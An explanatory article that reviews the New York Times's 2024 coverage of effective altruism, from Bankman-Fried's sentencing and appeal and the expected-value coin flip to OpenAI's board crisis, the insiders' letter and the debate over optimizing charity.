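# The New York Times on effective altruism in 2024: the Bankman-Fried sentencing, OpenAI and SB 1047

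## What was effective altruism, and what had the Times told its readers about it before 2024?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. It began in the late 2000s around a few philosophers at Oxford, and by 2022 several technology billionaires backed it and it had a following among people who build artificial intelligence. In 2024 The New York Times mentioned it in stories about the sentencing of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, the governance of the AI company OpenAI, a California AI safety bill (SB 1047) and charitable giving. The paper had previously covered the movement as a rising force in philanthropy and then, from November 2022, in connection with Bankman-Fried's fraud.

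### From bed nets to artificial intelligence

In its early years the movement was mostly about charity. Its members asked which organisations save or improve the most lives per dollar, and their standard answer was insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* reported that GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, calculated that it had saved over 36,000 lives in 2021 by directing over $187 million to nets and malaria medication. That is roughly $5,200 a life.

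Such estimates can be wrong. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe how Giving What We Can, an Oxford group whose members pledge a tenth of their income, lowered its 2009 estimate of how much good deworming pills do after outside reviewers found errors in the underlying data. The group could correct the estimate because there was evidence to check it against.

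The movement's other strand tries to reduce existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. It grew out of the same way of comparing causes. Effective altruists rank problems by their scale, by how much a given effort can achieve, and by how little other people are already doing. They compare options by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. With 8 billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If everyone who might be born later is counted too, the number becomes so large that bed nets can hardly match it.

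The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, became the best-known advocate of this way of thinking, known as longtermism. In *The Case for Longtermism*, he defined it as the view that making the far future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". He ranked advanced AI first among the neglected dangers because bad political actors could use it to entrench their power permanently, or people could lose control of it and end up with as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs.

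That conclusion changed people's careers. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, describes online forums where members urged one another to take jobs at the leading AI companies, especially those that seemed to need more watchdogs. Hao cites estimates that EA-backed funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years.

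The weak point in this reasoning is the probability, because nobody can run a trial on extinction. One person who gave to malaria charities told Taillandier and colleagues that big expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the movement, told MIT Technology Review that she found it very strange to conclude that doing the most good requires working on artificial general intelligence while people are starving. MacAskill's partial answer was that much of the work, such as preventing pandemics, would also help people alive today. That is a fair answer for pandemics, but for AI it depends on how soon one expects dangerous systems, which people disagreed about.

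### Earning to give

The movement applied the same reasoning to careers. In a February 2013 essay, *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, MacAskill recommended "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income.

A banker who earns $200,000 a year and gives away half can pay two charity workers $50,000 each. (*Getting Rich To Give It Away* (The Dish, 2013) quoted the salary range MacAskill had in mind, from $80,000 for beginners to over $500,000.) If she had joined the charity instead, it would have gained one worker at most, and perhaps nothing, since another applicant would probably have done similar work. The person who would otherwise have had her bank job probably would not have given away half the salary, a point that *Want to Give Back?* (WNYC, 2013) highlighted for listeners.

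In a paper of the same year, MacAskill put the advantage at 40 to 1. By Hao's account, he assumed that the earner funds two workers, both at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would otherwise have joined, and that half of the good she would have done in the charity job would have happened without her. Two times ten, divided by one half, is 40. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary. Without the tenfold difference in cost-effectiveness, the ratio drops to 4 to 1. The calculation, as Hao gives it, also doesn't subtract any harm done in making the money. Farhad Ebrahimi, president of a foundation that funds climate groups, raised that objection with MIT Technology Review before FTX fell, saying he doubted that anyone earns a tremendous amount except at other people's expense.

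### Bankman-Fried, FTX and the OpenAI board

Bankman-Fried was the idea's great success story. *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number*, a 2022 feature by Times reporter Nicholas Kulish, is the paper's fullest account of how he came to it. Bankman-Fried met MacAskill in 2012, while a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and told him he was interested in working on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning money and donating it. Bankman-Fried then asked the Humane League and other charities whether they would rather have his time or his money, and they chose the money. He went into finance, and in 2019 he founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By October 2022, Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $10.5 billion.

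His FTX Foundation had by then given away $140 million, including $90 million to long-term causes through its Future Fund. MIT Technology Review counted 262 grants and investments by the fund up to June 2022. The recipients included a researcher on long-run economic growth and another on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A political action committee he had established also spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who campaigned on pandemic preparedness and economic growth. Flynn lost the Democratic primary.

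In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and billions of dollars in customer deposits were missing. The foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million in all, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal (2022). The Future Fund had hoped to give $1 billion in 2022, but it would not be able to. Charities that had counted on promised grants looked for other donors. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

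The movement still had money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, had a fortune that the Times put at $12.7 billion in October 2022. They gave mainly through Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA causes, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. But Hao writes that EA fell out of fashion in the technology industry as quickly as it had caught on and that many people dropped the label, though the social networks and the concern about AI outlasted the label.

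Effective altruism was back in the news a year after the collapse, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. He returned within days. The Fortune newsletter *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) reported that at least two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. Roberts could not establish whether Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who reportedly led the firing, also belonged to it, and wrote that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, joked that everyone now agreed the only two things effective altruists had ever done were endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the OpenAI coup.

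### The Times in 2022 and 2023

The Times's 2024 pieces on effective altruism came from different desks, so a judgment in one of them is not the judgment of the paper. Newsroom reporters are supposed to describe events in their news stories and features, while columnists give their own judgments. Some columnists, such as the technology columnist Kevin Roose, write for the news sections, and others belong to the opinion department, which the paper runs separately from its newsroom. The opinion pages also print guest essays by outsiders, who speak only for themselves.

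The Times's opinion section covered effective altruism early and favorably. In October 2021 Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host, told listeners in his interview with GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2021) that the movement had strongly influenced him over the previous five or six years. In August 2022 the Times ran MacAskill's guest essay on longtermism, adapted from his new book, on the front of its Sunday Opinion section. He asked readers to imagine living every human life in turn, past and future. Even if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, and its population fell to a tenth of today's, 99.5 percent of that combined life would still lie ahead. He also cited his colleague Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. *Ezra Klein interviews William MacAskill* (Klein, 2022) followed on August 9. Rebuttals appeared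 elsewhere, including *The Case for Shorttermism*, an essay in the newsletter Nonzero that questioned whether saving the world requires concern for the unborn.

Kulish's feature ran in the business section on October 8, 2022. It was prompted by a court filing of Elon Musk's text messages, which showed MacAskill acting as a go-between for Bankman-Fried, who was considering buying a stake in Twitter. Kulish explained the movement well, covering the pledge to give a tenth, the bed nets, and the turn to longtermism and to causes that had, he wrote, "the ring of science fiction". But he quoted only insiders on it (MacAskill, Bankman-Fried and Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism), whereas MIT Technology Review, also writing before FTX collapsed, gave much of its article to critics. The Times endorsed Bankman-Fried's choice of career without reservation: "The experiment with the young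 man's career was, by any measure, a success." FTX collapsed about a month later. Hardly anyone outside the company could have known that was coming, but the Times had judged his career by the size of his fortune, the same measure that the case for earning to give relies on.

Five days after publication, the paper corrected a sentence about Open Philanthropy. It had originally reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's group had been working with GiveWell on Open Philanthropy since 2017. The corrected sentence said that Open Philanthropy began as a collaboration between the two groups and started operating independently in 2017. The correction is minor, but it concerns the funder that mattered most once Bankman-Fried was gone.

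Kulish also wrote the news report on the aftermath, which ran on the front of the business section on November 14, 2022 as *Collapse of FTX Strikes A Philanthropy Movement*. He reported that the collapse was a significant blow to the movement, which might lose billions of dollars in future donations. The news organisation ProPublica learned that two-thirds of a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biological threats was on hold. Kulish also quoted Moskovitz, who did not yet know how to repair "the damage Sam did". The article still defined effective altruism neutrally, as an approach that applies data and evidence to doing the most good. These details come from *FTX's Collapse Casts a Pall on a Philanthropy Movement*, a reprint in Taiwan's United Daily News. Several of the Times articles discussed here and in later sections are also reprints from other newspapers, whose editors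 sometimes shorten them, so a word's absence from a reprint is weak evidence that the original lacked it.

The opinion pages had become less enthusiastic by then. In a column written in the weeks after the collapse, which Artdaily reprinted as *The case for a less effective altruism*, the columnist offered several readings of the movement without settling on one. On the most favourable, it was old-fashioned tithing with better data. It could also flatter high achievers, who might tell themselves that getting rich was a duty. On the harshest, its utilitarian roots would always lead to wicked means for noble ends, and the columnist granted that Bankman-Fried's career lent support to that view. The columnist's own, milder complaint was that a world in which all rich people maximised utility would have fewer beautiful buildings and parks, and that donors should leave room for attachment to a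 particular place or community.

In February 2023 the Times published *'Effective Altruism' Led Bankman-Fried to a Little-Known Wall St. Firm* (2023), a news article about his years at Jane Street, a trading firm with a reputation for tight control of risk. According to the summary under the headline, the tenets of a philanthropic movement had drawn him there, not a wish to learn about risk. Richard Chappell, a moral philosopher, pointed out in a forum post titled *Headline* that the article contained little about effective altruism and did not really explain the philosophy, while many of the readers' comments were hostile. Chappell is sympathetic to the movement, but his point is reasonable, because a reader new to effective altruism would have learned little more than its name and who its most notorious member was.

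Roose gave a much fuller picture in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, published on July 11, 2023. He had spent several weeks inside Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. He described EA as "Moneyball" for morality, after the book about statistics in baseball, or less kindly as a way for hyper-rational people to convince themselves that their values are objectively correct. He wrote that effective altruists had been among the first to worry about existential risk from AI, that they had influenced every major AI lab to some degree, and that none reflected the movement's ethos as fully as Anthropic. Much of the company's start-up money had come from wealthy people close to the movement, including more than $500 million that Bankman-Fried invested before his fall. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was married to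 Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Roose also reported that Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, both rejected the effective altruist label.

He was imprecise in listing climate change among the long-term causes effective altruists had taken up. MIT Technology Review had noted that it was not a core longtermist cause, because longtermists think it unlikely to kill everyone. Despite the ties he listed, he found the anxiety of the people he met reassuring, and he thought the technology industry could use more of it.

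## How did the Times report Bankman-Fried's sentence, and how did it judge effective altruism as a way of giving?

On March 28, 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal court in Manhattan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. David Yaffe-Bellany and J. Edward Moreno reported the sentence in the Times that day. They wrote that prosecutors had asked for 40 to 50 years and the defense for six and a half, and that the law allowed up to 110. They compared the sentence with the 150 years Bernard Madoff got for his Ponzi scheme and the little over 11 years Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, got for deceiving her investors.

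Other reports agree with nearly all of this. Axios' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024) reported that the defense requested five to seven years, a range that includes the Times's figure. The Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*, added that the court's probation officers had recommended 105 years.

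The exception is the forfeiture, the sum Kaplan ordered Bankman-Fried to give up, which the Times put at $11.2 billion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Kaplan found that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, which adds up to $11 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024), which links to the court's minute entry, also gives $11 billion, and EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gives the more exact figure of $11.02 billion. Someone probably dropped the zero. The $180 million difference is less than 2 percent of the total and matters little in practice, since the order is a personal debt that Bankman-Fried says he could never come close to paying.

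In explaining the length of the sentence, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the witness stand and had shown no remorse for his crimes. He saw a real risk that Bankman-Fried would one day be able to do something very bad again, and he wanted to prevent that for a long time. He also refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for money that customers might eventually get back.

The defense had cited Bankman-Fried's charity. His lawyer Marc Mukasey said in court that he made decisions "with math in his head", without malice. Kaplan agreed about the math but drew the opposite conclusion, saying Bankman-Fried had weighed the chance of getting caught against the chance of large gains.

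The version of the Times report that other newspapers reprinted never uses the words "effective altruism". The closest it comes is a mention of Bankman-Fried's image as a "nerdy do-gooder". The original may have said more, but leaving the movement out would not have been unusual. The Associated Press account doesn't name it either, though it quotes the judge on expected value and mentions Bankman-Fried's "altruistic ideas". The omission is defensible in a news report on a sentence, because the jury convicted him of taking customers' money and his philosophy was not part of the charge. But a reader who wondered why a judge was talking about expected value at a fraud sentencing would have needed some explanation of where Bankman-Fried had met the idea of using it to do good, which Nicholas Kulish had given in the Times in 2022.

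### The coin flip

Kaplan supported his view with trial testimony from Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend and fellow executive. She said Bankman-Fried had once told her he would be happy to flip a coin that would destroy the world if it landed on tails, as long as heads would make the world twice as good.

If the world now has a value of 1, heads raises it to 2 and tails reduces it to 0. With a fair coin, the expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so the bet as the judge described it only breaks even. Someone who cares only about expected value would be indifferent to it, but would want to take it if the odds or the prize improved slightly.

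The philosopher Wenar (2024), in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, describes a version with slightly better odds, a 51 percent chance of creating another Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying all human life. The expected value is now 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2 percent. Bankman-Fried had said that he would play this game and keep playing it, double or nothing.

The game becomes absurd when it is repeated. With the 51 percent coin, the chance of surviving ten flips is about one in 840. Yet the expected value grows by 2 percent with each flip, reaching about 1.22 times its starting level after ten, because in the rare case where humanity survives, the world is 1,024 times as good as before. A player who maximizes expected value will therefore accept every flip and almost certainly end up with nothing.

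An insurance company can rely on averages because it makes many separate bets, and the gains on some cover the losses on others. In this game, one loss ends everything, so no later win can make up for it.

The 51 percent game is also a bad bet if the player values the second Earth at less than about 96 percent of the first, and most people would probably value it far lower than that. The player is betting with other people's lives, too, without asking them.

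Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had run his companies in the same spirit, and Bankman-Fried had risked other people's money without asking them. But an answer to a thought experiment is weak evidence about why someone committed a fraud. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he used FTX customers' money to cover heavy losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, after cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022. People with no interest in moral philosophy have done the same when their investments failed.

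### Whose reasoning was it?

Wenar, who teaches at Stanford, published his essay in Wired the day before Bankman-Fried was sentenced. He wanted to judge the philosophy as well as the man, whom he called "the perfect prophet of EA". He argued that the movement had taken expected value, a tool venture capitalists use every day, and offered it as a way to settle moral questions. He thought people who make these calculations alone can easily fool themselves. Someone earning to give is supposed to maximize his wealth, so he can tell himself that whatever enriches him is good for everyone, and that auditors and a chief financial officer waste resources.

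Wenar also argues that MacAskill is responsible, by MacAskill's own measure, for what Bankman-Fried did in finance. MacAskill measures what a person achieves by the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway, and he persuaded Bankman-Fried to go into finance. This is a weak charge against MacAskill, because a person can cause something without being to blame for it, and in 2012 he had no reason to expect a fraud. The argument is stronger against MacAskill's 40-to-1 estimate for earning to give, which included the earner's donations but not any harm done in making the money.

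The movement's leaders answered, with some justification, that Bankman-Fried had strayed from their principles. MacAskill had argued in his book on longtermism, published before FTX fell, that violating people's rights is almost never the best way to make the world better. Wenar himself notes that Toby Ord, another founder, has since presented a mathematical argument for caution about "doing the most good", and that Holden Karnofsky has expressed doubts too. But he thinks that MacAskill's passage on rights is too thin to restrain anyone, and that people who promote expected value can't disown it just when it leads to terrible results.

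Effective altruism taught people to use expected value to choose charities, causes and careers, and its case for reducing extinction risk rests on the same kind of calculation as the coin flip. But Wenar says Bankman-Fried was easy to recruit because he already thought that way. His willingness to repeat the bet without limit was also his own, and it seems at odds with a movement that spends much of its money on making extinction less likely. Taking customers' deposits went against what MacAskill had written.

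The movement's defense is still flawed, because a rule against violating rights that holds "almost" always lets the person doing the calculation decide the exceptions. The rule will fail to restrain the people who most need it, those who are overconfident or stand to gain.

### The appeal and the pardon application

On June 12, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture. Judge Barrington Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their money was safe, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*.

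Bankman-Fried had argued that FTX was always solvent and had only run short of cash when too many customers withdrew at once. Some of its investments did do very well. The cryptocurrency critic Molly White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic helped substantially to repay customers. EconoTimes reported that by the summer of 2026, payments had reached 105 percent of customers' approved claims. That figure overstates how well customers did, because the bankruptcy court valued their claims at the prices of November 11, 2022, and they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

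The appeals court relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, under which a person who lies to get someone's money commits fraud even if he never meant the victim to lose any. The judges wrote that it was "irrelevant" whether the things Bankman-Fried bought with the money later rose in value. So a favorable bet would not have helped him legally, even if he had calculated the odds correctly.

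The forfeiture was a closer question. At the November 2025 hearing, the judges suggested that $11 billion might be unconstitutionally large, according to the docket summary in Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. But they later found that it did not violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

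Bankman-Fried has also sought a new trial and a pardon. Kaplan turned down his request for a new trial in April 2026. Grinstein (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, reported on June 8 that his pardon application had appeared in the Justice Department's database. He asked for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which would not shorten his sentence but would restore rights such as voting once he had served it. White found this odd for someone who seemed desperate to get out of prison.

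On September 10, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In his petition, he questions whether prosecutors should have been allowed to show the jury evidence of customers' losses, and whether what he calls a "crushing fine" is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's reply was due on November 16. In a prison interview with The Economist on October 20, he still said he was innocent and called the collapse a run on the bank.

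### Should charity be optimized?

Emma Goldberg, a features writer for the Times's business section, examined effective altruism as a way of giving in *What if Charity Shouldn't Be Optimized?*, published on December 7, 2024. She argued that it had brought to charity the same habit that leads people to count their steps, calories and hours of sleep with gadgets and apps. In her view, donors who rely on empirical guides may skip the "painful process of paying attention" and lose the chance to share with others what gives their own lives meaning.

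Goldberg's main alternative came from Amy Schiller, a writer on philanthropy and former fund-raising consultant who had grown uneasy with donors who wanted to get the most for their money. Schiller thinks philanthropy should pay for "magnificence", in places such as nature reserves, cultural centers and houses of worship. Goldberg's example was Notre-Dame. After the cathedral burned in 2019 and rich donors rushed to fund its restoration, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, asked how many lives the money could have saved. Schiller thought this was the wrong question and wondered how anyone could put a number on a holy space. A Times columnist had made a similar complaint in the weeks after FTX collapsed.

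Singer's question has a rough answer. Donors pledged a billion euros within days. GiveWell estimated in 2020 that a bed net charity in Guinea saved one life for every $4,500, and at that price a billion euros would save more than 200,000 people. The real number would probably be lower, because malaria charities would run out of cheap ways to save lives long before they had spent it all. But it would not be small, and a donor who gives to the cathedral is choosing it over those lives, even if nobody calculates how many.

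Readers on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, made this point within a day. In the opening post, *NYT*, jackva (2024) called the article surface-level and complained that it repeated old criticisms without examining them. A commenter, David M, observed that people who say you can't put a price on something often do so themselves by preferring to fund it over something else. He allowed that Notre-Dame, with its millions of visitors a year, might be worth the lives, but he objected to the refusal to say so openly.

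Another commenter, Joseph Lemien, pointed out that researchers can already measure how much people value intangible things. They can ask whether someone would rather have an extra $100 a week or a local art museum, and then vary the sum. A third commenter replied that this partly supports Goldberg's argument, because donors who gave freely to the cathedral had shown how much it was worth to them. That is true, but what people are willing to pay depends on how much money they have. By this measure, a billionaire's affection for a cathedral can easily outweigh a poor family's need for a bed net, and effective altruists want to correct that imbalance.

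Some of the replies were less persuasive. One warned that giving to magnificence could turn racist, since the article had mentioned Notre-Dame but not the heritage destroyed in Gaza, Syria or Sudan. Another commenter answered that the article mentioned the cathedral because Singer had written about it. Thomas Kwa suggested that a journalist who had spoken to thoughtful people and still wrote a bad critique must have an agenda. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has published criticism of longtermism, made a more telling complaint. He had talked to Goldberg and tried to steer her toward newer and more substantial objections, but it didn't seem to have made much difference.

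Goldberg also objected on moral grounds, calling effective altruism "a permission slip for the accumulation of vast sums of wealth", as long as the rich give some of it away. Carmichael (2025), a retired professor of philanthropy in Canada, answered in *Prof. Calum Carmichael takes issue with a "simplistic" and "tired" take* that critics have long said this of big philanthropy in general. For example, some people had accused the donors to Notre-Dame of buying prestige, which Goldberg left out. He added that the movement's career advice now favors working directly on major problems over earning a high salary, and that most of its members are not rich.

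He is right that the problem is wider than effective altruism, but the movement still shares the blame. It advised people to get rich through "earning to give", which ordinary philanthropy doesn't do, and Bankman-Fried showed how badly that could go.

Carmichael's reply to the rest of Goldberg's argument is stronger. He says she divides donors into those who follow their hearts and those who follow the numbers, when many do both. Someone who cares about children may learn from a charity evaluator that vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills them, and give to prevent it instead of responding to the local hospital's flyer. The research helps that donor act on what matters to her.

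He also noticed that the Times had given its readers rather different advice two weeks earlier, in the holiday giving guide its opinion writers publish every year. The guide has often included charities that GiveWell or similar groups recommend. Goldberg made the argument in the business section, and the paper never adopted it as its position.

Goldberg sounded milder on the radio. In KERA's *The price of optimizing your donations*, she said that she had received a lot of pushback and praised effective altruists for asking who in the world needs money most. She agreed that giving should be about the recipient, and suggested only that donors hold back a little of their money and ask what gives their own lives meaning. Few effective altruists would disagree, since the movement's best-known pledge is to give just a tenth of one's income.

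Earlier that year Wenar had raised the harder problem of whether the numbers are right. GiveWell counts the lives a charity saves, but according to him it leaves out many of the harms that aid can do to other people. One of his examples came from the Times, which had reported in January 2015 (Wenar dates it to 2016) that people across Africa were fishing with mosquito nets and threatening their own food supply. GiveWell called the evidence anecdotal and said that the concern largely didn't apply to the nets its recommended charity bought. Yet Wenar writes that, by GiveWell's own estimates, almost a third of the nets are not hanging over a bed when monitors first check. That doesn't show that anyone is fishing with them, but donors who care about results could ask GiveWell about it.

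## What part did the Times give effective altruism in OpenAI's troubles?

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, it told the public only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". By the end of the year, reporters had found two explanations. One was that directors who feared AI could wipe out humanity removed Altman because they thought he was moving too fast. The other was that the directors no longer trusted him because they thought he had lied to them. Effective altruism matters a great deal to the first explanation but much less to the second.

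### Beliefs or trust?

The day after OpenAI's board fired Altman, the Times technology reporter Cade Metz wrote about a philosophical rift among the people building AI. By November 21, Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac had found more ordinary disputes. Directors had disagreed for months over who should fill vacant board seats, and Altman had confronted the director Helen Toner about a research paper that praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to Futurism, the Times had seen an email in which Altman said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The software developer Willison wrote in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* that the Times report was the first he had seen that offered even "a glimmer of an explanation".

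Others were quicker to blame the movement. Roberts quoted one reaction to the firing that called it, if the rumors were true, an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" that had destroyed $80 billion of value. "Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down. In The Wall Street Journal, Robert McMillan and Deepa Seetharaman's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* put effective altruism at the center, treating the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits. By the end of the month, CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) had described Toner as "a leading figure" in effective altruism, without giving evidence of her standing in it.

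This explanation falls short because it took four directors to fire Altman. Toner and Tasha McCauley had ties to the movement. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever had come to fear that AI could wipe out humanity, but people can fear that without being effective altruists.

The Times's fullest account appeared on December 9, after interviews with more than 25 people. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted it as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. In that version, the reporters gave both explanations for the firing. They wrote near the top that the directors believed Altman had been dishonest, then described the firing as the climax of years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance of profit and prestige.

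The reporters mentioned effective altruism once, when they described Toner as part of "the effective altruist community that believes AI could one day destroy humanity". That makes the whole community sound like an AI group, although much of it works on malaria or animal welfare. They also left out McCauley's ties to the movement, so a reader judging its influence on the board would have counted one director instead of two.

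Most of the incidents in the article concern Altman's honesty. Directors worried that he wasn't telling them everything about his plans for an AI chip project, which he had discussed with investors in the Middle East. After the dispute over Toner's paper, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people who knew of the conversations. McCauley said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations quite differently.

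Beliefs do seem to have mattered once the fight began. When an executive protested that the board couldn't have a duty to let the company die, Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Few company directors would say that, but OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit to build AI that benefits all of humanity, and its board was supposed to put that goal first. Toner was taking OpenAI's own rules literally, which a director could do without belonging to any movement.

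### The WilmerHale review and Mira Murati

As part of the deal that brought Altman back, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the ouster. On February 28, 2024, Isaac and Metz reported in the Times that the firm might present its findings as early as March.

On March 7 they and Mickle reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had played a "pivotal role" in Altman's ouster. Isaac (2024) wrote on Twitter that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. Murati responded that evening in a note to colleagues, which Isaac also posted. The Decoder summarized the Times story in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), including a private memo she reportedly wrote, and later added her denial.

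The story made a plot by effective altruists seem less likely. Murati was a senior executive at the company that sold ChatGPT, and she had raised questions about Altman's management. If she had doubts too, the directors' beliefs about extinction could hardly be the whole explanation.

OpenAI announced the review's outcome on March 8. It said WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The firm found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the firing, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but had rushed, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman got his board seat back,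 and three new directors joined.

If that is right, the Journal's explanation was wrong, because a movement that wanted to slow AI down would have cared about the pace of development. OpenAI had a commercial reason to rule out safety concerns, because they might have frightened customers. But it could also have helped Altman by blaming the directors' ideology, and its summary doesn't mention effective altruism.

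The summary leaves open the most important question, whether Altman had misled the board. A breakdown in trust could mean that he lied or that the directors were too suspicious. The full findings might have settled it, but OpenAI never released them. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report and that OpenAI had published only a summary.

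In April 2026 The New Yorker revealed, in an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, that there was no report to publish. People involved in the inquiry said WilmerHale had only given oral briefings to two directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had both joined the board after close conversations with Altman. Six people close to the inquiry said it seemed designed to limit transparency, and an employee interviewed for it thought the investigators had wanted to acquit Altman. Some of the lawyers called their work independent and careful, and Taylor said there had been "no need for a formal written report". In 2024, then, the Times and everyone else had only about 800 words on OpenAI's website to rely on.

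Toner gave her own account that May. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for whatever worried the board, and that after years of this all four directors concluded they couldn't believe him. She also said that after her paper appeared, he lied to other directors to get her removed. Toner had reasons to defend the firing, but her account fits what the Times had reported from unnamed sources in December.

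### The insiders' letter

On June 4, 2024, the Times published an article by Kevin Roose about a group of OpenAI insiders, including nine current and former employees, who accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. The text reprinted by the NZ Herald names five former employees: Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance; William Saunders, a research engineer; Carroll Wainwright; Jacob Hilton; and Daniel Ziegler. Several current employees endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, also signed it.

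They asked AI companies to stop using nondisparagement and nondisclosure agreements, to tolerate open criticism, and to give staff a way to raise safety concerns anonymously. They also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry. Their unpaid lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, said that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes, while many dangers of AI might not involve breaking the law.

The exit agreements were the group's best-documented complaint. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. Roose credited the news site Vox with revealing the agreements in May. OpenAI responded then, before Roose's article came out, by promising to drop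 the clauses and release former employees from them. It also said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the clauses.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told Roose that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate. She added that employees could already use an anonymous hotline, probably the one the board had announced in March. Her reply didn't address the complaint by the letter's signers that they could take their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

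About halfway through, Roose wrote that "some of the former employees have ties to effective altruism". He described the movement as utilitarian-inspired and concerned with existential threats from AI, and added that critics accused it of promoting doomsday scenarios. He didn't say which employees he meant or what the ties were, though they could have been jobs, grants, pledges to donate or a few friends. The article included no reply to the critics from anyone in the movement.

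The sentence is useful for judging the group's predictions. Roose then reported that Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. People from one community may make similar forecasts because they learned the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. But the ties have no bearing on whether OpenAI threatened people's equity, which could be checked against the company's own paperwork. A hurried reader might have discounted that complaint along with the forecasts. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up $1.7 million is better evidence of his sincerity, and Roose did report it.

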